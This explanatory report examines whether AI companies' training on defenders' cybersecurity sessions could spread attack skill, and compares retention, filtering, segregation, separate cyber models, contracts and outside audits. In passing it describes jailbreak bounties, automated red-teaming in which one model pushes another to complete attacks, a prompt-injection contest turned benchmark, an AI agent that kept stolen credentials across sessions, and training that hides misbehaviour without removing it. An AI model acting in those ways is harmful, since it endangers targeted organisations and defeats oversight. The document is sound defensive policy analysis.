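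Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested warnings on a model with three billion parameters. Enkhbayar fine-tuned copies of it on clean code mixed with different material about insecure code. Enkhbayar then had each copy write ordinary software, such as database queries and login systems, and counted how often the result was insecure.

| Material added to the training data | Outputs with insecure code |
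|---|---|
| None (the original model, without fine-tuning) | 16.7% |
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings not to use it | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Passing mentions, as in fiction or news | 23.3% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

Training a copy of the model on the warnings hardly helped. Every output from that copy also contained a warning, so it seems to have learned to write the warning and the bad code together.

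The percentages are consistent with 30 outputs per copy, which would mean 25 insecure outputs without warnings and 23 with them. That sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from the warnings. The increase from the original model's 5 insecure outputs to 23 with warnings is much too large to be chance, but the increase to 10 with descriptions could be, so the effect of descriptions is also uncertain.

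Enkhbayar suggests that warnings fail because describing something and doing it activate overlapping features inside a model. The evidence comes from a different, smaller model, so this explanation may not apply to these results.

The experiment mainly measured the model's tendency to write insecure code. The original model already did this some of the time, and the training made it do so more often. That makes it a worse programmer, but it would take a separate test to show whether it also became better at exploiting such flaws.

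*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a way to reduce the bad behaviour that models can show in unrelated conversations after training on insecure code. The researchers added a standing instruction to the training examples that called the model malicious. Models trained this way rarely misbehaved under normal instructions. But they did misbehave when an instruction resembled the one used in training, and to some extent when it mentioned writing code, even if it asked for secure code. The added instruction had made the behaviour less visible without preventing the models from learning it.

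The label may have worked better than Enkhbayar's warnings because of where it was placed. Enkhbayar's model learned to write the warning itself, so it could write the warning and then continue with the bad code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, the label was in an instruction given to the model, and nobody gave that instruction in normal use.

The timing of tags on harmful text also matters. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compares a model trained with these tags during pretraining with one given them only in fine-tuning. The researchers then trained both on harmless maths problems, which can weaken a model's safety training. Afterwards, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded about 8% of the time with early tags and about 30% with late ones. This is good evidence that early tags make safe behaviour last longer, but it doesn't show that the model with early tags had less harmful knowledge.

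Some developers want the model to keep the knowledge contained in harmful training text. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* describes rewriting such passages to explain the risks while keeping the useful facts. This makes sense for a model that has to recognise dangerous requests or help defenders. But because the facts remain, a developer who wants to keep an attack method out of a model has to remove the method from the training data, not just add a warning.

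### What companies disclose about reuse

In *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI said it uses red teaming both to evaluate models and to train them to be safer. Anthropic says its contract workers' adversarial testing helps "improve our models". Neither company says in these statements that it uses the testing records only to train classifiers. Anthropic describes the rule-breaking exchanges that trained its cyber classifiers without saying whether outside testers supplied any of them.

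Anthropic says that joining its Trusted Tester Program from a consumer account counts as opting in to training. It doesn't explain in that statement what the testers do, and they may be trying out new features rather than looking for misuse.

Bounty rules mostly deal with secrecy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, model outputs and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. That keeps a successful jailbreak from spreading, but it doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from training on the records. Anthropic invites researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5's cyber safeguards through HackerOne. HackerOne promises not to train on researchers' confidential data, but that promise doesn't cover Anthropic, which also receives the reports.

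Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public contests, has broader terms. Its *Terms of Service* (2024) allow it to use people's inputs and the resulting outputs to develop and improve its services, unless it has agreed otherwise. People who entered its contest at the hacker conference DEF CON had to accept Gray Swan's terms. The company could collect a lot of material, since its *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge with leading AI companies in October 2026.

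Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that Anthropic uses to test its models. According to Anthropic, Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights. Gray Swan's terms appear to let it use contest entries to improve Shade, though that doesn't show it has done so. In one publicly known case of reuse, 1,130 attacks from a contest with 28 prompt-injection scenarios became a benchmark that Anthropic now uses. Gray Swan ran the contest with two government institutes and several AI developers. The benchmark's attacks worked well across different models, so they would also be good material for training an attacker.

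### Where testing could add attack skill

None of these disclosures compares a general model trained on testers' records with one trained without them, so they can't show whether the records have increased dangerous capabilities. The experiments with labels and warnings can't show this either, because they measured how models behaved rather than how well they could carry out attacks.

Training on records of a model carrying out a task is more likely to build skill than training on single questions and answers. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as an agent that writes and runs code, then asking security experts whether what it built is dangerous. If the agent succeeds, the record contains every step of the attack and an expert's grade, much like a record from a penetration test.

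Anthropic runs similar tests automatically. A model without safeguards gets up to 400 calls to push a protected model into completing an attack in an isolated environment, and a program checks whether the attack worked. Opus 5's safeguards stopped nearly all of these attempts, so few of the logs should contain a complete attack. But as with the Firefox grader, a developer could use the tasks and the checking program to train a model to carry out attacks, even without those logs.

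## Technical ways to keep data and skills separate

The surest way to keep defenders' sessions out of training is not to store them. But a model would still learn from published write-ups and gain attack skill from ordinary coding. Limiting what a general model learns could address all of these sources. The best results so far come from biology and medicine, in models far smaller than the leading ones. Security knowledge is harder to leave out because so much of it is programming.

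A developer has five main options, and can combine them. It can store no sessions, store them with restricted access, filter the training data, confine the skill to a removable part of the model or a separate model, or leave security tasks out of its general models.

### Storing nothing

Zero data retention breaks the chain at the first link, and nobody needs an experiment to show that it works.

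Misuse is hard to catch when it is spread over many harmless-looking requests. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards both put that memory in the customer's own cloud storage. The consultancy Convective explains OpenAI's version in *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*:

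1. A safety classifier refers an exchange for a closer look, or a sampling rule selects it.
2. The system encrypts the prompt and the reply and writes them to the customer's storage. They expire after 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index and a pointer to each record, but no copy.
4. If the automated checks find a problem, OpenAI receives an alert without the content.

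Anthropic's system produces what the company calls a Safety Case, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The customer's security team can pull the case into its usual monitoring software. The case contains no prompts or replies, so the team has to look up the conversation in its own storage. The system is meant to catch attacks like one Anthropic documented in September, in which an AI agent passed tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords between sessions. That operation targeted about 50 organisations.

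| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| What the checks cover | Exchanges that a classifier or sampling rule selects | A rolling window of the customer's traffic |
| Who runs the checks | OpenAI | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed services |
| Who investigates an alert | The customer, which can choose to share content with OpenAI | The customer |
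| Stage reached | Phased rollout to API customers since 22 September 2026 | Public beta in November 2026, with Microsoft's cloud still to come |

Pogorelec also reports that Anthropic's system doesn't use the conversations to train models or classifiers. That covers the uses left open by Anthropic's June promise, which ruled out only the training of "new Claude models".

Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether these systems catch as much misuse as central storage would. Gogia thinks the design is feasible but hard to verify. The checking software has to read the text even if no employee does, and customers mostly have to trust that the software does nothing else with it.

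In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a privacy infrastructure team at OpenAI, discusses two hardware tools that could reduce the need for trust. Confidential computing runs a program in memory that the machine's operator can't read. Remote attestation lets a customer confirm which program is running before releasing its encryption key. If the approved program couldn't copy text elsewhere, the customer would have technical evidence that its sessions weren't reaching a training set. Tetali lists software updates among the open problems, presumably because each update produces a new program that somebody has to approve.

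### What zero retention leaves behind

Even when a customer has zero retention, parts of OpenAI's API can store content. As of late November, OpenAI's documentation lists several, including the agents, conversations, files and batch-processing services, where some content stays until the customer deletes it. A defender who runs a long search for flaws through the agents service could therefore leave a full trajectory on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's rule against training on API data without permission would still apply to that trajectory.

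OpenAI can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models by giving written notice. Under Private Retention, it then keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and its staff can't read them unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it can instead impose Safety Retention, which lets it keep sessions that its classifiers flag and have staff read them. The classifiers often flag security work.

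Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention. A result might record that a request looked like exploit development. Anthropic could infer from it what its customers are working on, but the result contains no method for a model to learn.

The customer pays for the extra storage and takes over the investigations. The developer gives up whatever its next model would have learned about defence from the sessions. A developer that already promises not to train on business customers' data loses almost nothing by this.

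### Keeping sessions behind a fence

A company that needs the records, for example to investigate misuse, can keep them and still bar them from training. Such data segregation breaks the chain at the second link. A sound version has four parts:

- **Separate storage:** the people and programs that assemble training data have no access to the place where the sessions are.
- **Purpose labels:** each record carries a list of permitted uses, and the software that builds a training set rejects any record not marked for training.
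- **Provenance records:** the developer logs where every training example came from and what it was made from.
- **Deletion:** the company erases each session on a fixed date, along with any copies.

Trusted access programmes make the labelling easier. OpenAI tells customers to reserve a workspace for internal security work and to keep customer-facing products out of it. The rule is meant to control who uses the model, but OpenAI could also use it to label the whole workspace as defensive without classifying each session.

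The main weakness of restricted storage is that it doesn't control copies. For example, a safety reviewer might paste part of a flagged session into a report on a model's mistakes, and another team might turn that report into practice tasks. What the session teaches would then reach training, even though the original never left restricted storage. A provenance record would reveal this only if it covered the report and the tasks as well as the session.

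Fencing needs little computing power, but it takes careful engineering and constant upkeep. It also lets the company train on the records later. That is useful if customers give permission, but it also means the company could later decide to remove the fence.

### Why deletion after training is harder

Leaving a session out before training only requires removing a file from a list. Afterwards, no file or set of weights corresponds to that session. In its simplest form, each training step follows this rule:

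**new weights = old weights − step size × gradient**

The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows which way to change the weights to reduce the error on the current examples. It depends on the current weights, so if a session changes them at step 1,000, the gradient at every later step is computed from slightly different weights. The developer therefore can't remove the session's influence by subtracting its original contribution at the end.

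To remove a session's influence exactly, the developer has to go back to a copy of the model saved before the session entered training and repeat the rest of training without it. If the session entered during fine-tuning, the developer can restart from the pretrained model, which takes much less compute than repeating pretraining. The developer would also have to find any synthetic data the affected model generated and any later models trained on that data.

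Unlearning adjusts a trained model until it no longer shows certain knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether the knowledge was gone. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy on those other facts, so unlearning had mostly hidden them rather than removing them.

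A company that discovers it accidentally trained on defenders' data should not rely on unlearning if outsiders can train the model further. Unlearning gives some protection for a closed model, because users can't change the weights to recover the hidden knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

Filtering also works at the second link, but it selects records by their content instead of their source, so it can remove a published exploit as well as a customer's session.

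The best-known test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to build models with little knowledge of biological threats. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents and a classifier to select which of those to remove. They then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the filtered text. The filtering used less than 1% of the total computing.

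The filtered models did poorly on questions about biological threats but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 300 million tokens of relevant text for up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted this well, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, had rarely lasted more than a few dozen steps.

The protection failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, because the models could still understand and use it. This matters a lot in security because attackers can give a model a newly published fix, as Xiao and colleagues did when they had Mythos Preview build exploits from Firefox patches. Removing old patches from the training data wouldn't stop a model that programs well from reading a new one.

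*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) describes a similar experiment by Anthropic on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering the pretraining data reduced the model's above-chance score on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third, which is useful but left most of the measured knowledge in place.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published by Rathi and Radford in January 2026, describes a more precise method that removes individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. They tested it using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Token filtering reduced medical ability as much as document filtering did while harming other abilities less, and it worked better on larger models. The largest filtered model did about as well on medical text as an unfiltered one trained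 with a seven-thousandth of the computing power, though even that model was small by current standards.

Token-level filtering would suit security sessions, which often mix useful repairs with attack code. A developer could train a model on the patch and leave out the exploit a few lines above it. But exploit development would be harder to filter out than medicine, which has its own vocabulary, because writing exploits draws on the same memory handling, debugging and planning as ordinary programming. A filter strict enough to remove all of that would make the model a poor coding assistant.

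Filters also make mistakes. In an invented example, a developer has a million coding sessions, of which 10,000 contain a working exploit. Its filter catches 95% of those and wrongly removes 2% of the rest:

- It removes 9,500 sessions with exploits.
- It removes 19,800 harmless sessions.
- It lets 500 sessions with exploits through.

Zhuo and colleagues made small models clearly better at hacking challenges with just 486 successful sessions. The 500 sessions that the filter misses here would have less influence because they would be mixed with almost a million others. But since a few hundred sessions can improve a model, a filter that catches 95% of hacking sessions doesn't necessarily remove 95% of the skill.

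### Confining knowledge to a removable part

A developer can also train a model on sensitive data but confine what it learns from that data to a removable part. Vetted defenders would get the complete model, and the public would get a version without that part. The skill would still exist, but most people couldn't use it.

FlexOlmo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a working example of such a model (Shi et al., 2025). It is a mixture of experts, meaning it contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Developers normally train all the experts together, so what the model learns from one dataset spreads through many of them. In FlexOlmo, each data owner starts with a copy of a public model, freezes it, and trains one new expert alongside it. Because every expert has learned to work with the same frozen model, developers can combine the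 experts later without joint training. They can also leave one out without retraining the others.

The researchers tested models with up to 37 billion parameters on 31 tasks. Adding the separately trained experts improved the public model's average score by 41% in relative terms. When they left out the expert trained on news, the model got worse at news tasks but kept most of its ability on other tasks.

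For defensive work, a developer could train one expert on the sessions of customers who agreed, and include it only in the trusted access version. If a customer later withdrew permission, the developer could remove or retrain that expert alone, which avoids most of the deletion problem. However, the model would be more complicated, and the public version would also be worse at defence.

FlexOlmo was designed to give data owners control over their data, and the paper didn't test whether leaving out an expert removes a dangerous skill. Leaving one out would remove only what that expert had added. Any attack skill in the shared public model would remain, and for a leading model that could be most of its attack skill.

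*Gradient Routing* (Cloud and colleagues, 2024) introduced a related method that can handle incorrectly labelled data. The developer reserves some of a model's weights for a sensitive subject. When a training example is labelled as being on that subject, training changes only the reserved weights. Once those weights have begun to specialise, examples on the subject without the label tend to change them as well. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights, which also removes much of the effect of the examples without the label.

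Shilov and colleagues improved on this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a small model on English Wikipedia and confined its knowledge of biology to parameters that could be removed. When some of the labels were wrong, their method removed more biology than ordinary filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. Restoring the biology then took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

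The method therefore helps most where a filter is weakest. But a Wikipedia article about cells is easier to separate from the rest of the encyclopedia than an exploit is from the rest of programming. Testing the method on code would require repeating the experiment and measuring whether deleting the reserved weights prevents attacks while leaving the model able to write and repair software.

### OpenAI's separate security models

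Training a separate model for defenders is simpler than building one model with removable parts, and OpenAI already does it. How well this contains the extra attack skill depends on whether that skill is only in the security model or also in the general model it came from.

GPT-5.5-Cyber did little to confine offensive skills to a restricted model. OpenAI offered it for authorised offensive testing, such as penetration testing and exploit development, with stronger checks on who could use it. CyberScoop described it in November 2026 as mainly a change in permissiveness. If so, GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, had nearly the same skill in its weights, and only its refusals and other safeguards restricted access to that skill.

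OpenAI went further with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it trained from the general model GPT-5.6 Sol to do advanced security work. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber scored only slightly higher than Sol on ExploitGym2, a test of exploit development. As noted earlier, Sol did better under some conditions. The special training therefore added little exploit skill, and the large difference was again in which requests the model would carry out.

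According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI also trained the model to refuse some especially risky requests, such as looking for weak points in live systems.

GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI released on 5 November, may be a clearer case of confined skill. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as better at finding and fixing flaws, and says OpenAI trained it to find and validate exploitable ones while "staying within the scope that researchers set". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* (Riley, 2026) reports that it is a version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI at first offered it only to a small number of approved customers because of the danger of misuse, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Measuring how much attack skill this keeps from the public would require comparing it with Astra on the same exploit tests, with refusals off in both.

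These descriptions cover the tasks the security models were trained on, but not whether any of those tasks came from defenders. The training data for GPT-6 Astra included synthetic examples and tasks written by hired professionals, and OpenAI could have produced security tasks in the same ways. Its promise to enterprise customers should rule out training on their sessions unless they opted in.

A skill kept in a separate security model can still spread through that model's outputs. If OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to write training examples for its next general model, the general model could acquire the skill even if the examples contained no customer records. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has done this, but developers routinely use strong models to generate training data for later ones. A developer that wants to confine a skill therefore needs a rule about the security model's outputs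 as well as its inputs.

### Leaving security tasks out

Finally, a developer can leave security tasks out of a general model's training, whether the tasks come from customers, hired experts or a generator. This also works at the second link. It is cheap, because the developer doesn't build or buy the tasks, and it needs no special architecture.

It is also the only one of these methods with public results from a leading model on security tests. As described earlier, the results are mixed. Claude Opus 5 became much better at attack without training on such tasks, but it completed fewer exploits than Mythos 5.

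Defenders seem to lose little when finding flaws, where Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5. They could lose more in work that requires proving that a flaw is exploitable.

The exclusion is easy to break by accident because many security repairs look like ordinary coding. It would mean more if the developer published its definition of a security task and applied that definition to synthetic data too.

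### One session under each option

The bank engineer's session, with its flaw, rejected patch and accepted patch, might also contain a short exploit that the model built to prove the flaw was serious.

1. **Nothing stored:** the AI company discards the session once it has answered. The exploit may trigger a safety check, in which case an encrypted copy sits in the bank's own storage for up to 30 days. The next model learns nothing from it, unless the bank publishes an account of the flaw.
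2. **Fenced storage:** the company keeps the session for 30 days with a label that forbids training. If the engineer clicks thumbs down on the rejected patch, a second copy goes into the feedback records under different terms. The fence holds only if the bank has switched that button off or the label blocks the copy as well.
3. **Filtering:** this matters only if the bank has agreed to training. A document filter would probably discard the whole session because of the exploit. A token filter could leave out the exploit and keep both patches, so the next model would still get some practice at reading payment code and spotting its flaws.
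4. **A removable part or separate model:** the company trains a security expert on the complete session, exploit included. Vetted defenders benefit from it, and the public version runs without it. The public version still has whatever attack skill it learned elsewhere.
5. **No security tasks:** the company excludes the session if somebody classifies it as security work. If the classification is "repair a bug in a payment system", it goes in.

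Storing nothing is the best protection for this one session. A developer that wants to learn from defenders who consent would do better to train a separate model on their sessions and keep that model's outputs away from its general models.

### The options compared

| Option | Link it breaks | Best evidence | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store nothing | The company keeps the data | Follows directly, if the company keeps its promise | Harder misuse detection, and no learning from sessions | Exceptions, services that store content, published write-ups |
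| Fence the data | The data enters training | Little public evidence | Engineering and upkeep | Unlabelled copies, or a later change of policy |
| Filter the data | Dangerous content enters training | *Deep Ignorance* and Rathi and Radford, on biology and medicine | Some harmless data lost | Missed examples, information in the prompt, overlap with coding |
| Confine the skill | The stronger model reaches people who misuse it | FlexOlmo and Shilov and colleagues, neither on security | A weaker public model for defence | Skill already in the general model, or outputs reused in training |
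| Leave out security tasks | Security practice from any source enters training | Claude Opus 5 | Possibly less reliable proof that flaws matter | General coding still teaches attack skill |

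## Usage policies, contracts and outside checks

Access barriers, filters and deletion deadlines protect defenders' data only if a company uses them. Contracts can require the company to do so, and usage policies can bar customers from passing on what a strong model produces. Checking is the weak point, because although several outside organisations were working inside Anthropic or OpenAI or preparing to by early December 2026, none had a publicly described task of finding out whether defenders' sessions are used in training.

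### What customers agree to

OpenAI's rules for Daybreak illustrate customers' obligations. Customers may use it only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. They must also accept a policy against cyber abuse, which forbids using even ordinary security techniques maliciously or without permission. A tester hired to examine a bank's website would break this policy by also testing its payroll system without permission.

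OpenAI also forbids customers to resell Daybreak, relay other people's requests to it or build it into a product that outsiders use. A consultancy could therefore run Daybreak on a client's network with the client's permission, but couldn't give the client a login. Security companies that want to offer OpenAI's models to their own customers need to join a separate partner programme, which OpenAI expanded in August (OpenAI, *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026).

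Technical controls back up some of these rules. Reduced refusals are off by default, and an administrator turns them on for particular employees or projects. GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved internet addresses, so a reseller would have to send every buyer's requests through the approved network. OpenAI still doesn't expect its vetting to stop all misuse, according to its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*.

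These rules mainly affect the last step, where a stronger model reaches people who misuse it. They don't restrict what OpenAI may do with a customer's sessions.

### Copying a model through its outputs

Attack skill can spread even if the original developer never trains on data from customers' use. A Daybreak customer could have the model break into 1,000 practice systems, keep the successful sessions and fine-tune an open-weight model on them. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. If the customer then put the new weights online, anyone could download them, and neither OpenAI's safeguards nor its monitoring would apply to the copy.

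Zhuo and colleagues needed only a few hundred training sessions to make small models better at hacking. A busy security team could plausibly produce that many in its normal work.

Normann and colleagues' experiments suggest that hiding a model's reasoning makes copying less effective. OpenAI treats its models' raw reasoning as sensitive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists this reasoning as part of the privileged access the non-profit lab had to negotiate. Even when the reasoning is hidden, a copier can still see what worked from the commands and their results.

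Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict training on their models' outputs. Daybreak's help page details the ban on third-party access but omits the restriction on training, so customers have to look for it in OpenAI's other terms. OpenAI could add it to the Daybreak page with almost no effort.

The rule should also cover logs that a customer passes on. Alias Robotics' logs, for example, contain many outputs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and a partner that receives them may never have agreed to either developer's terms.

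Copying is hard to detect. A developer might notice thousands of similar requests, but a legitimate search of a large codebase produces those too. A total ban on copying would also hurt defenders who want their own private model, which Mayoral-Vilches recommends having. A developer could let them train one if they agree not to release the weights.

### What a developer would have to promise

An effective promise to defenders might read like this:

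> The company will not train any model on sessions, ratings or feedback from its trusted access programme, except classifiers that only detect misuse. The same rule covers anything made from those records, including summaries, synthetic examples and practice tasks, and applies for as long as the company holds any of this material. A customer can release a session only by separate written consent. If the policy changes, the new rules apply only to sessions that start after the customer has agreed to them.

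The table compares this with the promises that Anthropic and OpenAI make to business customers.

| Point to settle | Current promises |
|---|---|
| Which data? | Both companies cover business customers' sessions. At Anthropic, clicking a feedback button or joining the data-sharing programme releases whole sessions. |
| Which models? | Anthropic's contract bans training "models", which should include classifiers. Its June promise about safety records covered only "new Claude models". |
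| Does it include derived data? | Neither company's basic promise mentions practice tasks or synthetic examples made from a session. |
| For how long? | Anthropic says it "never will" train on enterprise data without permission. Neither company explains what happens to derived material after it deletes the original. |
| What if the policy changes? | Anthropic's June retention rule overrode agreements that customers had already negotiated. |

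Derived data is the hardest kind to write a rule for. If a bank reports that Claude keeps missing flaws that involve two programs, no contract can make Anthropic's staff forget it. A workable rule would let staff act on the general lesson but not reuse the bank's code, commands or other details. It would also require them to record where the idea for each practice task came from.

Anthropic's June change allowed it to designate a model as a "Covered Model" if its abilities were a substantial step up. New data rules then applied to that model on every platform, though customers could keep their old terms by staying with older models. The change affected data retention rather than training, but a company could introduce a new training rule in the same way. Defenders who need the strongest model would have little choice but to accept it.

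### Who could check

To test a promise about training, an assessor would need to trace samples of a model's training data to their sources, examine how staff wrote practice tasks, and talk to the engineers who assembled the data.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is probably best placed to do this at Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls their access "employee-like" and gives training information as an example of what the company can share with evaluators but not with the public.

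METR's published work at Anthropic has dealt with other questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative to keep it from competitors, but METR could say that it had done so and freely share its main conclusions about risk. A report on training data would probably face similar redactions, so the public might learn whether Anthropic had kept its promise without seeing the evidence.

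Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says embedded evaluators can verify that a company is "keeping its safety commitments", but adds that no standards exist yet for what they should see or how they should report it. Evaluators may have no reason to check companies' promises about training unless the companies treat those promises as safety commitments, and not only as a matter of confidentiality.

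In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company says assessors' access can include training data, depending on what each evaluation needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an assignment in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, the longest of the assignments with a published length.

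| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject | What it could learn about defenders' data |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control | It sees relevant training data, selected for a different question |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | It sees models attempting training tasks, but perhaps not where the tasks came from |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | It sees transcripts from earlier training runs |
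| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Probably very little |

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say these arrangements fall far short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

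These limits would matter a great deal in an outside check on training data. If a defender's session got into a training set, the engineer who put it there would be the person most likely to know. But Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Transluce's agreement with OpenAI could be a model for outside checks. Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and it will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. An assessor with the same rights could ask to see the source records for a sample of security training tasks, and customers would at least learn if the developer refused.

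Six American companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments, on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January. No date has been set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the listed commitments mentions customers' data. OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling the accord, so the new auditing may have much the same scope as those assessments.

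The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of what they trained a general-purpose model on, and the official template includes a section on user data. This is the only one of these checks that requires every developer to report on users' sessions. But a developer can answer in general terms, without separating defenders from other users or listing the practice tasks it built from defenders' work. So even if a summary revealed that a company trains on users' data, it couldn't show that a particular bank's sessions were left out.

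### The cryptography findings

Companies also do their own defensive work, which no customer contract covers. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

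Anthropic had been more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on now, so a detailed write-up could help attackers until everyone has moved to newer methods. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

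If the findings stay secret, nobody can train on a published write-up of them. The effect on the companies' own training is less clear, because the statement doesn't mention training data. Restricting access would keep the findings out of future general models only if the restriction also applied to the people and programs that assemble training sets. A promise limited to a trusted access programme wouldn't cover these records, so the draft above would need to include a company's internal security tests.

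Keeping the records out of training wouldn't remove the models' ability to find such weaknesses. The models helped find these without having learned about them from earlier records, so another strong model might find them too. That is presumably why both companies are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, restricting the findings gives defenders more time but doesn't protect the old cryptography permanently.

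### What restrictions cost defenders

Anthropic and OpenAI already forgo most of the benefit they would lose under a ban on training, because they don't train on business customers' sessions by default. Extending the ban to sessions from maintainers and independent researchers would probably make the next model only slightly worse at defence. If one of those sessions revealed an unfamiliar kind of weakness, the developer could ask for permission to train on that session alone.

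Banning training doesn't reduce monitoring, which suffers only when the company can't store the sessions or have its software read them.

Strict terms could also push defenders toward open-weight models, much as Anthropic's retention rule kept some customers from using its strongest models. A bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers sends no sessions to the developer, so it drops out of the feedback loop. But the bank probably gets a weaker model, and the developer can no longer detect misuse by the bank's employees. Such a shift would weaken the feedback loop but could easily make security worse overall.

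Secrecy rules have a different drawback. Unlike a ban on training, a ban on discussing findings prevents defenders from warning one another. GAO, the US Congress's watchdog, reports in *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) that several experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge for defenders.

### Whether defenders gain more

The best-known evidence that defenders benefit is that Glasswing's first partners found 10,000 or more serious flaws. But finding a flaw protects people only once someone fixes it. When Anthropic announced the total, it did not say how many flaws had been fixed, and it said that verifying, disclosing and patching them had become the bottleneck. In Anthropic's separate searches of open-source software, maintainers had fixed 6% of reported flaws as of May and 12% by early November.

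Glasswing also reaches few organisations directly. Anthropic added about 150 to the original 50 or so in June, but it estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools. The partners' importance partly makes up for their small number. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, so one fix can protect many users.

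Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has been less optimistic. In September its chief technology officer for architecture, Dave Chismon, argued that AI favours attackers because defenders can't yet use it as freely. Martin (2026) noted at the time, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were releasing patches at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

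That had changed by 24 November. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen AI-assisted attacks increase markedly since September. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the agency attributed their speed and low costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks, which they combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

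This is poor evidence for the feedback loop, but it shows defensive work helping attackers in another way. Security professionals built these frameworks to test their own defences, and attackers used the same software. GAO describes a similar case from June, in which an attacker's AI agents looked for new techniques in security research and tried them against security products. Neither case required a model to train on defenders' records. The illegal resellers also show that a ban on resale can fail, although the NCSC's account does not link them to a trusted access programme.

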